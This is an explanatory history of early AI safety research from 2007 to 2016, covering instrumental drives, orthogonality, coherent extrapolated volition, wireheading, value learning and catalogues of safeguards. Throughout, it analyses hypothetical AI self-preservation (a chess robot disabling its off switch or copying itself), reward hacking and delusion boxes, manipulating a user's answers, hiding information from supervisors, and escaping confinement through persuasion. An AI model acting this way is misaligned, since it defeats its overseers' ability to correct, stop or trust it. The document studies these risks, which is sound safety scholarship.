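# How AI safety became a research field, 2007–2016, and the safeguards it proposed

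## What AI safety meant, and what came before 2007

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing unintended harm, from everyday accidents to catastrophes. In 2007, two small institutes and a few independent writers worked on it. By the end of 2016, the field had university centres, teams inside AI companies, its own funders and several published research agendas. The people who built it disagreed about much, including how soon the danger would arrive, but they agreed that making machines more capable would not by itself make them safe.

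Advocates of a separate field started from how engineers fix ordinary software, which is to release it, wait for users to report faults, and repair them. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) argues that this routine fails for a machine much cleverer than its testers, because its first serious fault might leave nobody able to repair it. (Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville; his co-author's name is evidently a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker.) Computer security aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, but the paper argues that for a superintelligent system the only acceptable number is zero, which it concedes no security system has ever achieved. The argument assumes that a single failure could be beyond recovery, which many AI researchers did not accept. The paper recalls that early critics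 treated the subject as science fiction or pseudoscience. It estimates, without citing a source, that about a hundred people were working seriously on the problem in 2016.

### The terms

Most of the arguments in this history use a few terms from computer science and economics. Machine learning means building a system whose behaviour comes from data or experience rather than from rules written by a programmer. To build a spam filter, for example, engineers give a program many messages that users have marked as junk or genuine, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its classifications match the users'. Engineers call this adjustment training. Deep learning, the dominant kind of machine learning since about 2012, uses neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple calculating units. Training changes the strength of the connections between these units.

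An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment in pursuit of a goal, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it steers around a living room to pick up dust. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The machine tries a route, receives a number, and over many attempts comes to favour the behaviour that brought high numbers. The reward function is the rule that assigns those numbers. If it gives one point for every gram of dust that enters the bag, a machine that tips the bag out on the carpet and sucks up the same dust again will outscore one that cleans the room and stops. Designers had seen similar results in practice. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker mention learning programs that rode a bicycle in circles around the target, paused a game to avoid losing it, and repeatedly touched a football because touches earned credit for possession.

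A utility function also assigns numbers, but it scores whole outcomes, and theorists use it to describe an idealised agent that picks whichever action has the best score on average. The average weights each possible outcome by its probability:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

A route planner's utility function might score a journey as minus its length in minutes. If the motorway takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 60 minutes on the fifth, its average score is −28. The back road always takes 30 minutes and scores −30, so the planner chooses the motorway. But suppose the driver has a train to catch, the 60-minute journey would miss it, and the utility function subtracts a further 100 for that. The motorway's average falls to −48, and the planner chooses the back road. A good deal of AI safety theory concerns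 what a powerful agent would do if its utility function left out something important, such as catching the train.

How well real machines fit this picture is debatable. Burden (2023) notes in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that reinforcement learning agents typically learn to maximise average reward, but humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously maximise anything.

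The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Such a machine would outdo the best doctors at diagnosis, the best engineers at design, and the best people at nearly every other mental task, whereas a pocket calculator beats everyone only at arithmetic. Researchers call a system of any strength aligned if it pursues what its designers or users intend or value.

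### Accidents and misuse

AI can cause harm by accident, as when a self-driving car fails to see a lorry, or through misuse, as when a fraudster uses a program to imitate someone's voice. Nobody wants the outcome of an accident, but in misuse somebody does, and the program works as its user directs. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker trace accidents either to engineering mistakes or to the system's surroundings, and they separate errors in learning from errors in performance. Their example of a learning error is a much-repeated story about an image classifier that was supposed to recognise tanks but learned to tell apart the backgrounds of the photographs.

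They regard deliberate malice as the worse danger, because someone who builds a harmful system on purpose can include every other kind of fault. They also hold that a safeguard must withstand hostile people to count as one. By their count, the field had produced hundreds of papers on making a machine safe but, apart from their own work, none on how somebody might make a malevolent one. Most of the safeguards that researchers proposed between 2007 and 2016 were defences against accidents.

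It is harder to establish how common accidents already were. The same paper lists 16 failures from 1959 to 2016, ten of them in the last two years, and finds an exponential trend. But the list mixes a fatal car crash with a Go program's loss of one game to a human champion, and its entries come largely from press reports. The trend may reflect growing press interest and wider use of AI as much as any change in the systems themselves.

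### Wiener, Good and Vinge

The worry was much older than the field. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and author of *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines, set out one version of it in *Science*. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued that a machine can produce things its makers did not put into it. His evidence was a program that learned to play checkers. A simple checkers program scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and played the move with the highest total. The learning version also stopped from time to time to work out which weights would have fitted its won games better than its lost ones, then used those weights in later play. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed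 it, though it remained clumsy in the endgame.

Wiener concluded that people can stop a machine only if they learn in time that it needs stopping. A machine that works faster than its owners can follow may finish the damage before they understand what it is doing. In his most everyday example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In his most serious example, a machine learns to fight from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. He therefore advised checking, before anyone starts a machine too fast to interrupt, that "the purpose put into the machine" is what its owners want and not just something that resembles it.

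A fast machine with an incomplete instruction is enough to cause this problem, even if it is no cleverer than its owner. Wiener gave no method for specifying the right purpose. According to Timelines' online chronology, *Timeline of AI safety*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell wrote in 2016 that Wiener had stated the problem clearly and that it was still unsolved.

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the idea that machine intelligence might escape human control altogether. Alan Turing had come close in 1951, when he said he expected thinking machines to outstrip people quickly and at some stage to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good explained how this could happen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine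 could design a better one, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's reasoning shows that each improvement could lead to another, but not how fast this would happen or whether each step would be as easy as the one before. Later disputes about the explosion have largely been about those two questions.

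*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, which did not happen. His guess that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks more accurate since the rise of deep learning. By 1970 he was more cautious. In passages from that year that Muehlhauser collected, Good rejects the idea that people could simply cut the power, because the machine could recommend its own operators, choose ones with little reason to resist it, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that designers must attend to the machine's motivation. He also asked for an association to consider the matter and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

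Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the idea of an intelligence explosion to a wider public in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). At a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, he predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because existing models of the future would stop working at that point.

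In much of his paper, he argued that the obvious precautions would fail. He illustrated the problem with locking the machine up through a thought experiment in which you are confined to a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, you could surely devise some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. He also argued that building strict rules into the machine would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, which competition would favour, and that a legal ban would only ensure that somebody else built one first. These last two arguments concern human competition more than machines, and they have perhaps aged best because they hold for systems well short of superhuman.

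Vinge was more open about the weak points in his argument than his reputation suggests. He allowed that individual neurons might do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the hardware of the day fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude and the Singularity might never come. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at the edge of the visionary fringe or beyond it. Burden considers Rees's scepticism reasonable because nobody had yet backed the claims with a formal framework or observations.

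### Two institutes

Good's association took thirty years to appear, but its founders at first intended to build the machine themselves. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to 27 July 2000 and names Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky as its founders. Yudkowsky, who became its main theorist, was twenty. The mission stated in the institute's filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 it launched a programming language for this purpose, which it cancelled in 2003.

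In those years Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the choice of its goals became the central problem. In 2004 he proposed that such a machine should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agreed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Burden describes it as more a design philosophy than a blueprint, and notes that it does not specify how much agreement would be enough.

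Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's point about confinement through role-play. In 2002 and 2005 he played a boxed AI while another person played its gatekeeper, and the gatekeeper let the AI out in all three games that Timelines records for those years. Three games between people already absorbed in the subject are weak evidence about real machines, but they do count against the idea that a determined human guard is enough.

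The institute was small. In the winter of 2005–06 the investor Peter Thiel offered to match donations up to $100,000, and the institute raised the full amount. It held its first Singularity Summit, a public conference, at Stanford in May 2006. It later sold the summit to Singularity University and agreed to change its own name so that the public would not confuse the two organizations (MIRI, 2013). Since January 2013 it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

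The second institute grew out of academic philosophy. In 2003, Bostrom had published a thought experiment about a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists interference, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal (theorists later called such subgoals instrumental). In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, funded by a small part of a gift of over £70 million from the entrepreneur James Martin. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes the gift as the largest the university had ever received. The institute was intended to last three years, according to its *FHI Final Report*. It studied humanity's long-term prospects, with AI as one subject among several, and being part of Oxford gave the subject an academic home that the Singularity Institute could not offer.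 Both institutes expanded greatly in the following decade. The Oxford institute closed in April 2024 because of bureaucratic obstacles, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, which draws on the final report.

### What to call it

For most of this time the subject had no settled name. The journalist Mitchell Waldrop introduced "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987, arguing that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, so somebody ought to think about which values. A 2005 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence outlined a field under that name. In a long 2001 document, Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for a system whose actions are on the whole benevolent and good for humanity. Work on machine ethics could begin with the rules a hospital robot should obey, whereas Friendly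 AI was from the start about keeping a self-improving superintelligence benevolent.

The term "AI safety" borrowed the tone of engineering. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker state that Yampolskiy coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", with "AI Safety" as its short form, in 2010 and presented the idea at a peer-reviewed conference in 2011. They allow that others may have used the phrase informally, and they cite a 1995 article with "Safe AI" in its title. The Singularity Institute's 2007 mission statement also included the phrase "Safe and Friendly Artificial Intelligence". Yampolskiy may well have been the first to use the exact phrase in a reviewed paper, but the evidence for this is his own statement.

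The name "AI safety" spread quickly. By 2016 a Carnegie Mellon workshop, the new company OpenAI and a grant programme funded by Elon Musk were all using it. It had also caught on with engineers who worried about household robots and self-driving cars and had no particular view on superintelligence. That breadth helped the field recruit but made the name less clear. Burden's chapter on the history of the catastrophic concern alone therefore used a narrower label, "AI existential safety".

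## First arguments and designs, 2007–2012

Bostrom's paperclip story of 2003 had illustrated how a machine with a harmless goal might come to resist interference. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist at Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto, turned the idea into a general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show the same few tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. These drives include protecting themselves, resisting any change to their goals, and gathering resources.

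### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute conference presentation, explains the steps using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He called a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether it uses neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

The argument starts with self-modification. A robot that can rewrite its own software can speed up its search for good moves, and the gain lasts for every later game, but an error that altered its goal would last just as long. The robot therefore has a reason to study itself closely before it changes anything. It also has a reason to write its goal down explicitly, because later versions will make changes too, and an explicit goal helps keep those changes in line with its present goal.

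Omohundro then turned to the economists' notion of rationality. Suppose a machine prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever improving its position by its own standards, and a trader could charge it for every leg of the trip. As Omohundro stated the expected utility theorem, an agent must either behave as if it maximised the average score of some utility function or remain open to such losses. Evolution and markets put pressure only on weaknesses that some rival is already exploiting, but a machine that inspects its own design can look for all of them. He expected such a machine to end up close to the economists' ideal.

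Such a machine judges every proposed change to its utility function by the function it has now. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement from Self-Aware Systems, describes an attempt to make the chess robot play checkers as well. The robot would resist because the change would make it play less chess. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored contents, or take up so much memory that the machine would benefit from deleting an unused part. A machine might also add retribution to its goals, and let its rivals see this, to deter an attack.

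The argument that the robot would protect itself is simpler. In an invented example, its utility is the number of chess games it plays over the next 100 days, at ten games a day, and there is an even chance that its owner will switch it off for good tonight. If the robot plays today, it can expect 10 + ½ × 990 = 505 games. If it spends today disabling the switch, it loses today's ten games but plays the other 990. It would still disable the switch if the chance of a shutdown were only 2 per cent, because it could then expect only 10 + 0.98 × 990 ≈ 980 games by playing today. The calculation doesn't assume that the robot fears death or dislikes its owner. The same reasoning applies to acquiring space, time, matter and free energy, which help with almost any goal. A robot whose utility counts only chess games has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

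If a designer subtracted 1,000 points for touching the switch, the robot would leave it alone, but it could copy itself onto another computer, losing no points and gaining nearly as many games. Omohundro made a similar objection to bans on self-improvement. A system with an aversion to editing its own code might build a second program to run the improved version, because a capable planner would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. He thought designers would do better to accept self-improvement and work on the system's goals.

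Omohundro had expected his audiences to agree that this was a problem and start thinking about safe designs. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that some listeners instead stood up red in the face and screamed, while his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the argument.

### Bostrom's two theses

Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted guesses about other minds, such as the natural reply to Omohundro that a machine clever enough to outwit its owners would also be wise enough not to want to. He wrote a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited and Oxford University Press published in 2008. His draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) began by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. His best-known illustration is the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which monsters with insect eyes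 carry off women in torn dresses. The artists presumably never asked whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. They treated her attractiveness as a fact about her rather than about human observers.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) quoted that passage and built a more formal position on it. His orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom thought such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values.

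Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths can object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover those truths and act on them. Bostrom argued that it might not, even if such truths exist. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, a machine might lack whatever faculty lets people grasp moral facts, or might grasp them but have stronger desires that conflict with them.

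The thesis concerns what is possible. It refutes the assumption that intelligence guarantees good motives, but it does not show how likely a particular method of building AI is to produce bad ones. Bostrom also noted that even if almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is possible, designers may find it very hard to give a machine the goal they want.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is a more cautious version of Omohundro's drives. It holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom listed preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most adults, for example, file tax returns without any urge to do so, because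 filing keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with almost everything else they want.

Each aim on the list has exceptions. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as some copy with the same goals survives. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to become cleverer. Bostrom's example of an agent that doesn't need more intelligence is the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself, and digests part of its own brain. Agents that face rivals of similar power, or lack easy ways to turn raw materials into something useful, may not find expansion worthwhile.

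Modest goals offer less protection than they appear to. Suppose a superintelligence has to make exactly 32 paperclips. It can never be certain that it counted correctly or that all 32 meet the specification, so it can raise its expected utility slightly by checking again. If checking doesn't reduce anything else it values, it will keep checking and will gather more resources to check with. Bostrom drew the related conclusion that a machine's long record of cooperation would be poor evidence of what it would do after its circumstances changed. For example, a machine that calculates digits of pi might help people while their help brings more digits, and turn on them once it expects to calculate more without them.

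### What the argument assumes

Omohundro used the expected utility theorem to argue that powerful systems will become utility maximisers. Bostrom accepted most of Omohundro's conclusions but pointed out a weakness in this step. A clever bookmaker can drain money from an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or simply refuses to bet, loses little by staying inconsistent. Removing every inconsistency takes effort that may not be worthwhile.

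Another gap in the argument is that consistency alone does not produce Omohundro's drives. A program that only displays the time behaves as if it maximised a utility function that deducts a point whenever the running program displays anything else. A stopped program loses no points, so this function provides no reason to prevent a shutdown. To produce the drives, the utility function also has to score how the world turns out later, and the system has to be able to affect that. Even the chess robot would leave its switch alone if it counted only today's games, because disabling the switch would take away ten games and add none. Bostrom built this condition into his version, which starts from an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future".

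Another doubt concerns systems that engineers train rather than program. Training does not write the scoring rule into a network as a goal, and the result may be a set of habits that work in familiar situations. People are similar in that someone cooking dinner usually stops when the food is on the table and does not devote unlimited effort to making sure of it. Some of the early theorists openly chose to discuss a different kind of machine. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside the reinforcement learning agents of its day and considers a future design whose utility function assigns value to states of the world.

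Defenders can reply that the argument survives in a weaker form. A system does not have to be perfectly consistent to notice that a shutdown would stop it from finishing a task. It needs a goal that extends beyond the present moment, an adequate picture of its own situation, and some freedom to choose its means. Buyers of AI have good reason to want all three. Omohundro would add that a system with such a goal will correct its own inconsistencies, but this assumes much of the goal-directedness he set out to prove. A later post from the AI company Conjecture, *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, describes much debate over whether advanced AI will pursue fixed goals. Its title gives one possible answer, that a machine could acquire a utility function by learning.

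The reply seems right, but it limits a prediction about all advanced AI to systems that meet certain conditions. How strongly a trained system would resist correction depends on how far ahead it plans and what it plans for, which researchers can learn only by studying actual systems.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

If a machine will protect whatever goal it starts with, a mistake in that goal may be permanent. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had already reached this conclusion, and he thought that no short list of moral principles could be safe. Imagine, he suggested, that human motives are a sum of components, U1 + U2 + U3 and so on into the hundreds, and that programmers manage to copy the first ten. The machine would disregard U11 to U245. It might keep everyone from harm at the cost of their liberty, because liberty was not on the list. (He added that human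 psychology does not really run on utility functions, which makes the mismatch worse.)

Yudkowsky's alternative, coherent extrapolated volition, rests on the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky called what Fred really wants his "volition", and the process of working it out "extrapolation". This means imagining a Fred who knows more, thinks faster, is closer to the person he wishes he were, and has grown up further in the company of other people. If Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it, the murder is not part of his volition.

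Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable a person's wants would be, muddle is how much they would contradict each other, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as he or she is today. A strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If the whole calculation proved too chaotic, the machine should call a programmer or shut itself down.

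None of this amounts to an algorithm. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the paper "doesn't say how to do it", and he described the central procedure as "something complicated". A programmer who wanted to implement it would need a sufficiently detailed model of every human mind, and a rule for changing each model to represent more knowledge or longer thought. The choice of rule matters because two people could become wiser by different routes and finish with different views, and the programmer would have to decide which routes count. Asked how the extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky answered that it should approximate what would happen if someone gave you new knowledge, let you think for a year, and saw what your opinion was after fifty years of growing up. This describes the result he wanted but gives no method for computing it. He called his three measures provisional, and within two days of writing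 he had changed his mind about the rules for weighing agreement.

Yudkowsky left so much open because he meant humanity's extrapolated wishes to be only a starting point, which could replace the whole procedure with something better. This let the programmers avoid settling moral questions for everyone else, but it also meant that they could not guarantee a decent outcome. He accepted that, even after extrapolation, 80 per cent of humanity might be selfish enough to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refused to write in a bill of rights to prevent this, because he thought that if he drew up ten rights he would get at least three wrong. As a possible last check, he suggested letting a single trusted person look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it.

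Yudkowsky later came to think that nobody should attempt coherent extrapolated volition with a first advanced AI. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the online reference work Arbital, recommends that the first such system carry out some limited task instead. In 2023 he added a note about Thomas Cederborg's criticism of Bostrom's parliamentary model, a proposal for combining conflicting wishes by having delegates bargain over decisions. If the bargaining fails, one participant chosen at random becomes dictator. Cederborg had noticed that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Suppose such people make up 1 per cent of the population, that their rule would be worth −100 to everyone else, and that anyone else's rule would be worth +1. The fallback is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person. Since this is worse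 than nothing, the other 99 per cent would give up the entire future to avoid it. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that unenhanced humans probably should not try to implement coherent extrapolated volition anyway.

### The delusion box

Reinforcement learning appears easier, because a person can watch the machine and reward whatever seems good instead of writing down human values in full. Omohundro had seen one danger in this kind of design. If a chess robot's utility is the number in its counter of games won, its best plan is to increase the counter without playing. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a button and ignored food.

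In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied the danger mathematically. They modelled their agents closely on AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. The environment contained a "delusion box", which gave an agent direct control over its own inputs. An agent with a camera, for example, could replace the camera's picture with any picture it chose. In a second stage of the analysis, the environment could also read and rewrite the agent's program, so the agent could in effect die.

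Ring and Orseau compared agents that seek reward, agents that seek a set goal, agents that seek to predict their inputs correctly, and agents that seek knowledge. The reward seeker is the clearest case, because its reward arrives as an input and the delusion box can supply the maximum at every step. If work earns 0.6 points a step and the maximum is 1, then 100 steps of work earn 60 points and 100 steps in the box earn 100. As the forum article *Delusion box* explains, the agent would switch to the box whatever happened to the world outside. Once it has full reward, only the length of time it keeps running and damage to its program can affect its total. Ring and Orseau found that, under reasonable circumstances, the reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. An agent built to earn reward from its supervisor would therefore have a strong motive to stop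 the supervisor from switching it off.

Of the four, they reported, only the knowledge seeker "behaves completely as expected". It would have no reason to use the box, since inputs that an agent writes for itself teach it nothing about the world. The same reasoning suggests that the other two would have reason to use the box wherever their success depends only on their inputs. A predictor could feed itself a constant signal and never be wrong, and a goal seeker whose goal is to observe a certain pattern could produce the pattern itself. But a pure knowledge seeker would make an odd assistant, because it could learn about people without helping them.

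These results describe the best strategy for an ideal agent that knows about the box. A real learner finds such a shortcut only by stumbling on it or working it out. Engineers later met milder failures of this kind in practice, which became known as reward hacking. Omohundro proposed defining utility by what should happen in the world rather than by what a counter shows. That is sound advice, but the designer still has to explain how a machine that knows the world only through its inputs can recognise a real game of chess.

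### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed a different replacement for reward. Dewey objected that a reinforcement learner's goal is always to receive reward, which is never quite what its owners are after. His value learner starts with a collection of possible utility functions, at least one of which should be close to what people want, and a rule that assigns each a probability in the light of experience. In the notation of ordinary arithmetic, it chooses the action with the highest value, where

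value of an action = sum over possible futures of [probability of that future, given the past and the action × sum over utility functions of (probability of the function, given that future × its score for that future)]

The new part is the inner sum, which scores each future by averaging all the candidate functions, each weighted by the probability the agent would assign it after living through that future.

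A forum post, *Value learners & wireheading*, illustrates the idea with a drone that brings you a sandwich either at home or at work. One utility function gives 10 points for a sandwich delivered to your office and none for a delivery elsewhere, and the other does the same for your home. The drone assigns the office function a probability of 0.7. Flying straight to the office therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and flying straight to your home has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the drone can message you first, losing 1 point for the delay, and your answer settles the matter, it will deliver to the right place either way, for an expected value of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 = 9. So it sends the message, because this design gives it a reason from the beginning to find out what you want. A drone with only the office function would gain nothing by asking, and a drone that collected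 reward would use your answer only so far as it affected the reward.

The drone's behaviour depends heavily on the rule that turns experience into probabilities, which the designer has to supply. If an office delivery were worth 20 points instead of 10, asking honestly would be worth 0.7 × 19 + 0.3 × 9 = 16. But if the drone could word its message so that you always answered "office", and the rule counted that answer as proof, the leading question would be worth 19. The drone would then ask it, and on three days in ten your sandwich would go to an empty desk. A better rule would ignore the answer and leave the probability at 0.7. The leading question would then be worth only 0.7 × 19 − 0.3 × 1 = 13, so the drone would ask honestly. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) worked out when agents that learn their values have this incentive to manipulate the answer, and described one type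 of agent that avoids it. The example also shows a problem with the scores. Doubling one function's points changed what the drone did even though what you want stayed the same, so a designer must find a fair way to put rival utility functions on a common scale.

Dewey's formula also requires the machine to search every possible future and every candidate function, which no computer can do except on tiny problems. Later work on human preferences kept the aim of learning values from evidence but used methods that engineers could run. Research on this aim continued in 2025, when *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* argued that people's values have a rational structure, so a machine could infer some values from other values as well as from behaviour. It also argued that the widespread use of simple utility functions had hidden this structure.

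## Catalogues of safeguards, 2012–2014

By 2012, proposals like Dewey's value learner were scattered across conference papers, blog posts and books, and their inventors had seldom compared them. Over the next two years, a few writers collected them and asked which deserved more work. These writers were mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI). MIRI's *Groundwork AI Safety Engineering* (2014) uses the term for a machine that can adapt to a very wide range of situations and consistently achieve its goals in them. It compares this to the way the computer Deep Blue could consistently win from a wide range of chess positions.

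### The case for safety engineering

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, complained that most papers on machine ethics were arguments over which school of moral philosophy to install in a machine. A machine might predict perfectly what people would call wrong and still have no motive to avoid it. They wanted a machine that engineers could verify was safe, preferably by mathematical proof, rather than one that agonised over moral questions and reached uncertain answers, as a conscientious person does.

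Yampolskiy and Fox's central challenge was to design a safeguard that still works after a machine has redesigned itself thousands of times. If each new version has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping the safeguard intact, the chance that it survives is about 37 per cent after 1,000 versions and about 5 per cent after 3,000. They therefore wanted every version to produce a proof that its next upgrade was safe, which outsiders could examine. They admitted that this might be impossible. Bugs multiply as programs grow, a hardware fault can alter a correct program, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

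In the meantime, the two authors recommended experiments on limited systems and borrowed precautions from other fields, including confinement from computer security and review boards from medicine.

### Measures by society

Kaj Sotala, a researcher at MIRI, worked with Yampolskiy to compare these precautions with those others had proposed. MIRI first published their comparison as a 60-page report with more than 250 references, and the journal *Physica Scripta* put a version online in December 2014. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) sorted the proposals into measures society could take, external constraints on an AI system, and constraints built into the system's design.

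They wanted a solution that would cover nearly every AGI, because precautions at one laboratory do not protect anyone from an unsafe AGI built at another. It also had to work whether machines gained power slowly enough for people to correct mistakes (a soft takeoff) or took effective control of the world within a few years or less (a hard takeoff). A takeoff that started slowly might speed up as machines took over more of the work. For example, if a project takes people 100 days and machines learn to do half of it almost instantly, people still need 50 days for the rest. Once machines can do 99 per cent of it, the project takes one day.

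One of the societal measures was the review board that Yampolskiy and Fox had proposed. It would decide whether a research project was narrow, such as software for sorting mail, or might lead to AGI. It could then supervise the riskier projects, limit their funding or ban them. Universities have had similar boards for medical and social research since the 1970s. Biologists largely followed the safety rules for recombinant DNA that they drew up at the Asilomar conference, even though a scientist who broke them might have gained an advantage.

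Sotala and Yampolskiy found no clear line between narrow and general AI for an AI board to use. The board would also need every country's cooperation, and a government that expected AGI to bring a great military advantage might speed up its own work when its rivals slowed down. Sotala and Yampolskiy still supported regulation, because they thought an arms race was one of the worst possible outcomes, but they did not claim to know what form regulation should take.

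The economist Robin Hanson thought people should worry less about what machines want than about whether they obey the law. He argued that if machines respected property rights, people could live on their savings, as pensioners do now without younger workers banding together to rob them. The survey counters with the example of horses in Britain, whose number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924, after engines took over their work. Every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. The comparison is imperfect because horses never owned anything. But property rights protect people only if someone can enforce them, and the survey concludes that enforcing them against much more capable machines would require other machines that are already safe.

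### Constraints from outside

Confinement, often called boxing, means running a system in a closed environment and allowing it only approved communication with the outside. Yampolskiy proposed asking a confined machine only "safe questions", which have a fixed list of possible answers that people could check without the machine's help.

In an example from Yampolskiy and Fox, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, exactly one of which works, and each would take three years to develop and test. If the scientist picks at random, finding the cure takes 4.5 years on average. A correct answer from the machine reduces that to three years, while a wrong one makes it six, no worse than an unlucky guess.

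The arrangement is safe because the owners ask so little of the AI. An AI that could send nothing out would be useless, and owners who want more help have to loosen the restrictions. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported a consensus that outside constraints might help for a while with less advanced systems but would not hold a true superintelligence. They still thought cheap, ready-made confinement software could be useful, because a team that built an AGI unexpectedly might have made no other preparations. But they worried that such a team would install the software and feel that it had done its duty.

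### Constraints in the design

The built-in constraints the survey covers range from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which it rejects as too ambiguous to program, to Dewey's value learning. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested a less ambitious approach, giving machines goals that are easy to satisfy. Suppose a machine's utility can never exceed 1, and it gets 0.99 as long as its supervisors keep sending it a certain signal. If it rebels, it gets 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so it will cooperate unless its chance of winning is above 99 per cent. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible might rebel at much worse odds, because winning could get it far more paperclips than cooperating.

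Sotala and Yampolskiy noted the weakness that such a machine has a reason to hide anything that might lead its supervisors to cut the signal. Its cooperation also depends on how much it trusts its supervisors. If it sees a 10 per cent chance that they will cut the signal by mistake, cooperation is worth only 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89, and it will rebel whenever its chance of winning is higher than that. In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that such designs are worth studying, but that nobody should rely on them alone.

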